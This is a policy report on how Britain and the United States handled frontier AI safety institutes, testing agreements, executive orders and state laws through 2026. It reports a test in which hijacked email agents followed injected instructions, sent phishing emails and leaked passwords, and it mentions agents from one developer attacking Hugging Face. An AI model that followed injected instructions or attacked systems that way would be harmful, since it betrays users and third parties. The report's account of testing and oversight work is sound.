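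LabourList's contributor, who wanted the bill to ban superintelligence and make UK AISI the regulator, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". This explanation is kinder than a wish to please Washington, and probably also partly true. Most MPs did not yet hear about AI safety from voters. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, though, 88% of respondents wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a serious risk, and City AM cited YouGov polling in which three-quarters supported legal powers for UK AISI. But people can support a proposal in a survey without caring much whether it happens, so ministers could delay the bill with little political risk.

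On 13 May 2026 the government presented its programme for the new session, in which Kyle had promised to introduce his comprehensive AI bill. The programme included a Regulating for Growth Bill but no AI bill.

### What went ahead instead

The government had moved much faster to promote AI. It published the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025, a month before it renamed the institute. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who later moved to Anthropic, wrote the plan, and ministers agreed to take forward its fifty recommendations. Most concern the supply and use of AI, including proposals for more public computing power, special zones where data centres can get planning permission and electricity more easily, and wider use of AI in public services. Clifford also recommended continued support for UK AISI. He wanted departments to tell the regulators they oversee to enable AI innovation,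 and regulators to report every year on how they had done so.

The Regulating for Growth Bill would take this approach to regulators further. Many British regulators already have a growth duty, which Parliament created in 2015 and which took effect in 2017. It requires them to "have regard" to the desirability of economic growth when they make decisions. This is a fairly weak legal requirement. An inspector who wants to impose a costly safety measure must consider whether it is proportionate and what it would cost business, but can still impose it if the danger justifies it.

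The bill would give a list of leading regulators a clearer legal mandate to prioritise growth. The government's examples were Natural England, the Environment Agency and the Health and Safety Executive. Ministers could also issue "strategic steers" defining what growth means for a particular regulator, according to City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda*. Inspectors would still have to protect people from danger, but in close cases the law would favour growth more than it does now, and ministers would have more say over how much.

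The government says that this is not deregulation, and that regulators must prioritise growth "without undermining their important core function". Two parliamentary committees doubted that ministers had worked out how to do this. In May 2026 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee supported the aim in *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*. It called for clear guidance on how to trade growth off against other duties, and wanted ministers to give regulators political cover when they took more risk. In June the Public Accounts Committee was harsher. Its report, *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity*, found that the Treasury did not know which risks it expected regulators to take, and had defined growth only as an increase in GDP, with no target or date.

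Without those answers, it is difficult to check the claim that core protections are safe. A regulator that accepts more risk to help growth protects people less in at least some cases, even if the trade-off is worthwhile overall. The bill would give ministers a large part in deciding which cases those are.

The bill also provides for sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product in real conditions while the authorities temporarily suspend or alter specific rules that would hinder it. Officials supervise the trial and can use the results to judge whether a rule was preventing harm or only causing delay, and whether to change it permanently.

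In October 2025, ministers had proposed sandboxes specifically for AI, called the AI Growth Lab. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals* listed healthcare, professional services, transport and robotics in manufacturing as the first sectors. It also gave the example of housing, where a typical application for a development runs to 4,000 pages and can take 18 months. The department wanted to find out which rules prevented officials from using AI to process applications faster. In July 2026 Kyle, by then business secretary, argued for the bill's wider sandbox powers after visiting Ocean Infinity, which operates crewless ships. The Department for Business and Trade's *UK to become world's fastest market to commercialise innovation with regulatory shake-up* explains that much of shipping law was written before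 such ships existed, so a company can struggle to test one legally even if it is safe.

This is a sensible use of a sandbox. A supervised trial is a much better guide to how safe a ship is without a captain on the bridge than rules that assume one is there. The risk is that companies and officials who want a rule gone will treat a few months without accidents as proof that the rule was unnecessary, even though rare accidents may not show up in so short a trial.

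Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, seems to have kept the policy. On 7 September his chancellor, John Healey, promised powers to help businesses test and scale technologies "from delivery robots to medical treatments" (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). These are probably the same sandbox powers, and Healey spoke of them as still to come.

None of this directly changes the position of a frontier developer. Sandboxes suspend rules on products such as ships and medical software, but Britain has no rules on training or releasing frontier models to suspend. The growth duty falls on regulators, and frontier developers have no regulator. The government could therefore have passed both the growth bill and the promised AI law without contradicting itself. But in December 2025 the technology department argued against a new law on the grounds that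 existing regulators could handle AI, and five months later the government proposed making some regulators give growth more weight. If the regulators that deal with AI end up on the list, ministers will be relying on them for protection while pressing them to be less cautious.

### Pressure for a law in autumn 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave supporters of legislation a concrete example. On 14 September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The next day Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. The government said a ban was not the right approach. Many people who want binding rules would agree, because a ban goes much further than compulsory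 testing. Rejecting it did not commit the government to either keeping or dropping the manifesto pledge.

Later that month, Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about AI, and he called for a single set of global standards. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the assembly that the United States rejected any global scheme of control. Hughes reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that British officials had told developers they expected full visibility of new models, and had threatened to legislate if they did not get it. But Burnham did not sign the initiative for global rules led by Norway and Finland, which more than 20 countries supported, including Germany and Canada. Jones connected this decision to Britain's access to American models.

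Burnham's threat conflicts with Jones's explanation. The more the government values the access it already has, the less it wants to provoke the companies or Washington by passing a law. Ministers have left the threat unfulfilled since 2024, so it probably does not worry developers very much.

On 8 October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government as struggling to agree internally on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Narayan, the AI minister, did not want to legislate "for the sake of doing a bill". That is a reasonable general principle, but the proposals before him were fairly specific. The short bill of 2024 had the clear purpose of guaranteeing that UK AISI could test models.

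Narayan set out his own approach at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared the present to the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so in 1833 the government created a factory inspectorate, initially with four inspectors. Narayan concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws.

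The comparison with the mill inspectors of 1833 supports the case for a law at least as well as it supports Narayan's caution. Those inspectors had a statute to enforce and a legal right to enter the mills. Britain in 2026 has the opposite of the problem Narayan described. UK AISI has over a hundred technical experts but no law for them to enforce.

The measures he announced were mostly about defence. The government would extend two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems. It would also examine stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out that little of this was a commitment. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises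 greater safeguards*, she noted that ministers would "consider" protections, "explore" a stronger cyber bill and "look at" the reporting of near misses. She found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She warned that even a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, and not to the companies whose AI carried it out.

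Her criticism was accurate about the speech, but a week later the government did propose a legal change. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The bill updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The amendment's stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with the details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. (Ministers make secondary legislation under powers in an existing act, and Parliament usually examines it less closely than a bill.)

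How much this would demand of developers is disputed. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that ministers would gain very broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise them if they refused. On her reading, the bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if an energy company or a data centre used its model. She also objected that Parliament would have little time to examine the clause, and that regulatory friction already delays British access to models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law during that time, so the British delays must have had other causes.

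Jack Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents and so has a commercial interest in strict rules, thought the clause did too little. He wrote in *Cyber security* that it lets the government gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary. When MPs debated the bill in late November, Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

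Smith may be right about what future ministers could do with the clause, and Miller may be right about what it requires at the start. Neither reading can be ruled out yet because so much depends on the secondary legislation. Even on the broad reading, the powers would concern cyber security, and they would not obviously let UK AISI test whether a model could help with biological weapons. The short bill of 2024 would have allowed this if its tests had covered the institute's normal range.

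### The institute's letter and Burnham's response

On 29 November UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about AI companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. They thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement, had come much closer in recent months. They concluded that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but stressed that they were highly uncertain. They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

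Part of their evidence was the institute's finding that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling faster and faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that this trend had continued with the strongest models since February. Skill at hacking is only indirect evidence about whether AI can do AI research, but the directors' warning about safety techniques does not depend on the exact speed of progress.

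Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. A cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he told the MPs that the attackers had apparently used AI tools. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, said AI had been a largely peripheral issue for him when he took office in July. He told the committee that he "had to be persuaded" to give the AI minister a cabinet seat and was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

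So the institute influenced the prime minister without any legal power. Its directors could tell him privately what they had learned from testing models, and he changed his priorities within days, although the attack on the department must have helped. What he then proposed was mostly international. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for agreement on four guardrails:

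- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The autumn budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

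None of the four guardrails currently binds developers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent testing, but they can decline both. The cabinet committee only coordinates ministers. A G20 compact would be a political agreement, so each country would still have to pass its own law to make companies comply.

The guardrails on reporting and independent checks would be the easiest to turn into British law. A duty to report serious incidents needs no breakthrough in the science of testing, and the 2024 plan would have given UK AISI a right to examine models. Human control is much harder to require by law, since the institute's directors had just told Burnham that nobody could show existing methods would be good enough for much stronger systems. The aim that AI should be a force for good is too vague to enforce.

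By then, at least one large developer was asking for similar legislation. In a November essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for AI laws that included risk assessments, testing, audits and independent evaluators, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His support makes it harder to argue that a modest testing law would drive the leading companies away, although other chief executives may disagree, and a company that supports a law in principle may still oppose some of its details.

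The cyber security bill was still the closest to becoming law. On 1 December the government promised to pass it and to add an amendment requiring a review of whether it should also cover government services. The bill will require essential services and their main technology suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with larger fines for those that neglect their duties. Leaving aside what ministers may later do with the AI clause, these duties fall on organisations that might be attacked.

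The G20 leaders will not meet in Manchester until 27 and 28 November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. He will also need the agreement of the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails, as the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) pointed out. Burnham did not announce a British law on testing or incident reports, which would need only a majority in Parliament. Labour has had that majority since July 2024.

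## The US institute, from AI safety to standards and innovation

The American institute is about as old as the British one and has always been much smaller. It began without a law of its own, and it has had three names. In 2025 the Trump administration shifted its focus from AI safety to innovation and competition with China. A year later the administration became alarmed about what new models could do to computer systems and took a much closer interest in testing the models. However, it gave the most important decisions to other agencies.

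### An office created without a statute

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which set out federal policy on AI safety. It gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that publishes measurement standards and technical guidelines. NIST is not a regulator, and companies mostly follow its guidelines by choice. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would house a new AI Safety Institute.

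An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can cancel it. No statute founded the institute, set its duties, guaranteed its budget or required the government to keep it open. Biden's order placed one duty on developers, who had to report the safety tests of their largest models to the government under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation. That duty would also end if a president cancelled the order.

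The institute got access to models through August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. These let it test the companies' major new models before and after release, and work with them to reduce the risks it found. Later that year, it tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with UK AISI. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which record what two sides intend to do and usually cannot be enforced in court. This made them weak, but it also meant they did not depend on Biden's order and could outlast it.

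### The change of direction in 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement directing his advisers on science, AI and national security to immediately review everything agencies had done under the old order, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The institute survived, but the advisers could have recommended closing it, and closure would not have required approval from Congress.

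Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach at the Paris summit on 11 February, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening the rules on American technology companies. He was also suspicious of large companies that asked for safety rules, since the rules might protect them from smaller competitors. This too is a worry about regulatory capture, but the feared result is too much regulation.

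Vance's speech did not directly change the institute, but on 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it instructions that closely followed the speech's themes. He complained that censorship and regulation had been passed off as national security for too long. CAISI would now help American companies innovate while checking that their systems met national security standards.

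The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) later described it as a call to examine and remove "onerous regulations" that held America back. The plan nevertheless gave CAISI a place in the president's AI policy, after six months in which the institute's survival had been uncertain. CAISI was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, look for security flaws and backdoors in the AI systems of hostile countries, and study whether Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions. It was also to bring federal agencies and researchers together to share what they learned about testing.

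### What left the mandate and what stayed

The table sets the institute's original tasks beside those in Lutnick's statement and the Action Plan.

| Task | US AI Safety Institute, 2023–24 | CAISI, from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Safety of and trust in advanced AI | American innovation and national security |
| Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Part of its testing | The centre of its testing |
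| Ways to authenticate AI-generated content | Part of the founding announcement | Not among the listed tasks |
| Known harms to the public | Test environments to help address them | Not among the listed tasks |
| Contact with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements, and the industry's main point of contact in government |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Evaluations for security flaws and political influence |
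| Foreign rules | Cooperation with allies on safety | Opposition to "burdensome" regulation of American technology |

Testing for dangerous capabilities changed least. In June 2026 the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described CAISI's work as pre-release testing for national security risks, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It traced this testing to the Biden administration. Britain's institute narrowed its work in a similar way.

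The last line of the table has no British equivalent. CAISI tests companies' models for dangers, but it also has to defend those companies against foreign rules. If it found an American model unsafe, the finding would help the foreign governments it is supposed to argue with. Being the industry's main point of contact creates a similar but less serious conflict, because any tester that relies on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with developers.

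### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). CAISI therefore had arrangements with five of the main American developers.

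NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements that let CAISI evaluate a model before its public release, test it again afterwards and carry out related research. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The work can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

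By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. That is a substantial number for such a small office, but it is hard to interpret because the announcement does not describe how thorough the evaluations were.

CAISI's agreements do not let it stop a release. NIST says they are meant to share information and encourage "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that receives a bad result can still go ahead without fully fixing the problem. No law requires the five companies that have signed to stay, or any others to join. NIST also lists understanding international AI competition as a benefit, which neither the 2024 agreements nor UK AISI's arrangements emphasised.

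CAISI's leadership was in disorder during these negotiations. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, became director in April and was reportedly pushed out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in charge when the agreements were announced and resigned a few months later.

### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. Congress had also provided up to $10 million in 2024, when the institute had agreements with two companies and had not been instructed to examine Chinese models.

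If one technical expert costs roughly $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for only 40 people and leaves nothing for computing power. Those people would have to test the models of five developers, study foreign models, write guidelines, answer industry's questions and represent the country abroad. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff for a narrower set of tasks. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, so the government as a whole can do more than CAISI's own budget would pay for, but those experts have other priorities.

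OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its motives are probably partly self-interested, since a single competent federal tester would suit a large developer better than many separate ones. But a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded tester, unless it was confident that the tester would remain unable to stop anything.

### Testing DeepSeek

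CAISI published its best-known evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 19 benchmarks covered performance, cost, security and political slant.

One security test measured how often AI agents reading a user's email could be hijacked, meaning that they followed hostile instructions in a message instead of continuing with their task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and leaked passwords. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as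 many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did.

The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss, and it is useful to any company choosing a model for an agent with access to private data. But the 8% does not show that the American models were secure. Developers train their models to resist common jailbreaks, so a test with a known technique partly measures which developers have already trained against it. UK AISI's specialists, with more time and their own methods, got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

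The evaluation also combined security testing with commercial promotion. It reported that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which helps buyers but has little to do with danger. Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI dominated and that relying on foreign AI was shortsighted. The department that tested this foreign competitor and found it worse also promotes American exports. The numbers may still be right, and the security differences were larger than any plausible choice of benchmarks alone would produce. But the department's role makes it important that other testers can repeat the work, and equally important that CAISI publishes its results when an American model does badly.

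Scale AI built a more recent test, DualChem, with CAISI under a research partnership from February 2025. Scale is an American company, partly owned by Meta, that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. DualChem contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The 30 or so frontier models Scale tested generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

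Researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question had high risk and low benefit, but they found no such pattern. The models answered most questions, even after recognising that the information might be misused. Their judgements of how serious a question was also differed significantly from the experts'.

Scale wanted to learn how much a model helps a novice, but correct answers are only indirect evidence of that. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may fail in the laboratory even with perfect instructions. Scale also keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but this means outsiders have to trust Scale's account of a benchmark on which its own customers are scored.

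### The pre-clearance plan

In early May 2026, the day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news reports said that the administration was considering an executive order on cybersecurity and the "pre-clearance" of new models. Pre-clearance would require a company to get the government's approval before releasing a model. This was a surprising idea from an administration that had spent a year attacking AI regulation. The reports came a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

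Trump was due to sign an order later that month but withdrew it. Technology leaders had already assembled at the White House for the ceremony, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the withdrawal to concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness (*Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, 2026). The executives' presence suggests that at least some companies had been prepared to accept the text in public, so the withdrawal was not simply the result of united industry opposition.

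It is unclear how much the order changed before Trump signed it on 2 June. TechTarget (2026) contrasts the 30 days of government access in the final order with a reported 90 days in the draft. That would be a big concession to developers, because two months can be a large part of a model's commercial life. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found the final text nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both accounts can be true if the 90 days came from an earlier draft or was one of the few things that changed. Neither account is evidence that the White House ever drafted a compulsory approval system.

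Executive Order 14409 rules one out as far as its own provisions go. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. What it sets up instead works in four steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
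2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency responsible for code-breaking and much of the government's cyber defence, decides this after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
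4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to strengthen their defences before it becomes widely available.

The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the scheme, and only CAISI's voluntary agreements would cover it. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-deployment evaluation, overlooking the 40 evaluations CAISI had already completed. The mistake is understandable, since the order does not mention CAISI. NIST's only role is as a body through which the commerce secretary is consulted. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber defence agency have the leading roles.

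The order cannot by itself require a private company to hand over a model. It cites the president's general authority under the Constitution and federal law, but no specific AI statute. A developer that ignores the scheme breaks no law, although it might worry about its government contracts or its relations with the White House.

The agencies had 60 days to design the details, and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official said in early August that they had finished. The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Classifying a test of hacking skills is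 reasonable, because a published test would guide attackers and developers could train models to do well or badly on it. Those reasons do not apply to the basic terms on which companies take part.

### The restriction on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licensing, the administration required a licence for two models. The Commerce Department did this by sending Anthropic what export lawyers call an "is-informed letter", signed by Lutnick. Export law allows the department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad, and a published list usually determines what needs one. An is-informed letter lets the department require a licence from a single company for a particular item without first changing the general rules.

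Export law also treats giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The letter therefore covered access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The law firm considered this an unprecedented use of export controls on AI models and on access to them.

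Anthropic said the government had cited national security without giving details of its concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It then switched the models off for everyone. A company that serves customers over the internet does not normally know their nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned other developers that they might now need ways to check it. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the department ended the directive on 30 June.

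For 18 days, a letter from the Commerce Department had an effect that no test result from CAISI, an office in the same department, could have had. The letter did not legally conflict with the executive order, because the order's disclaimer covers only what its own section authorises, and another section preserves the existing legal powers of federal departments. Those powers include export control, which is enforced with penalties.

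However, it is a poor tool for AI safety. The legal question is who receives the technology, but a model with weak safeguards is about as dangerous whether an American or a foreigner misuses it. The letter set no safety standard for Anthropic to meet and gave no public test that others could use to judge their own models. A law written for the purpose could have specified both. The lack of such a law created the kind of uncertainty that some opponents of AI legislation say legislation causes, because Anthropic learned the rule only when the letter arrived.

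### Who controls testing now

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021 to coordinate federal policy on cyber security. The director, Sean Cairncross, has no general power to give orders to AI developers, but his influence over testing has grown. The June order gives him a say in which models count as covered, and in September his office asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. Companies would have found it awkward to refuse so soon after the export letter.

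Cairncross also gained a role inside CAISI. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited him and Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to manage the centre jointly with the Commerce Department. This became public in October, when The Information reported that the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

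On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This change followed from a general instruction about wording, whereas the 2025 renaming had come with new tasks.

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on self-policing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's deputies come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, as Crowell & Moring report, and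 none runs CAISI or NIST.

The Force has 120 days to report to the president, which puts the deadline in early 2027. Its reported charter covers risks to energy, finance, transport, farming and the water supply, along with the possible costs of excessive regulation. It also covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If the Force recommends this, it will have gone further than Britain's AI minister had by October.

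The legal basis of the Force is thin. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relied on press accounts of the charter because the White House had not released detailed information. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The Force needs no new law for its present work, because a president can ask officials to coordinate and write a report. To make a developer do anything, it would need a new law or an existing power such as export control. Clayton expects oversight of AI to develop through dialogue and has pointed to the way financial regulators handle risk, though those regulators can fine the companies they talk to.

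In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked staff at CAISI to report to it informally. The head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, and CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed. Members of Congress had been asking why since August.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. This is a fair point, because the office has lost directors and staff and has very little money. ABC News reported no case of an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one if CAISI published nothing. CAISI's silence began before the October plan to move its officials, so the move cannot explain it, but the joint management that started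 around April might.

At the end of 2026 CAISI still held the agreements with developers and most of the government's experience of testing their models. The NSA had authority to decide which models were dangerous enough at hacking to enter the June scheme, and White House officials increasingly directed CAISI's work. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A statute would make it harder for a president to close the centre or let it decline, but Congress would have to separately add a right to examine models.

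## Federal and state AI rules in the United States

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the binding rules on American developers come from the states. A state can regulate any company that does business there, so a New York law can apply to a developer in San Francisco. The federal government can override such laws, and Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times since 2025, mostly without success.

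Under the Constitution, valid federal law takes priority over state law, a principle lawyers call preemption. Congress can pass an act that bars states from regulating a subject, and a court can block a state law that conflicts with a federal one, for instance because a company cannot obey both. Both routes require a federal law, or a regulation that Congress has authorised an agency to make, so a president cannot cancel a state law alone.

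Congress can set a floor for AI rules, which leaves states free to be stricter, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also forbid state rules without replacing them with federal ones. When developers ask for a single national standard, it matters which of these they mean, because a floor still lets each state add its own requirements.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first big American bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024. It applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 calculations to train (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*). Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and a yearly outside audit. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down, and they would have been legally liable for harm it caused (Michigan Public, 2024).

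The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had already weakened it that month. In July, Anthropic had published a letter asking him to drop a planned new state agency and to punish companies mainly after a disaster, instead of policing their precautions beforehand. Wiener dropped the agency but kept a smaller oversight board. He also removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. At that stage, the final text let the state ask a court to order changes but not sue for damages. The audits and the shutdown requirement stayed in. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

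Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. Earlier that month he told a software industry conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect on the industry", according to KQED. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he objected mostly to the bill's design. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would give the public a false sense of security, because it would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. It would also place strict duties on large models even when people used them for something harmless.

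These two objections conflict, since the first is a reason to cover more models and the second a reason to cover fewer. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought that a California-only law might well be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on evidence, and gave the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of how experts were gathering it. The institute's work thus became one of the stated reasons for not yet having a law that could compel developers to act, although the institute itself had no such power.

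### What the states enacted

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the threshold of 10^26 calculations that Newsom had criticised in 2024, but put a lighter burden on developers. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, no audits and no new liability for harm. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and the state can punish those that don't comply.

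New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislators had agreed to rewrite much of it, modeled on California's law. The table compares both laws with the bill that Newsom vetoed.

| | SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations and $100 million in training costs | Developers of models above 10^26 calculations, with most duties only for those above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers above the same two thresholds as in SB 53 |
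| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, protection for whistleblowers | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, dealings with a new state oversight office |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
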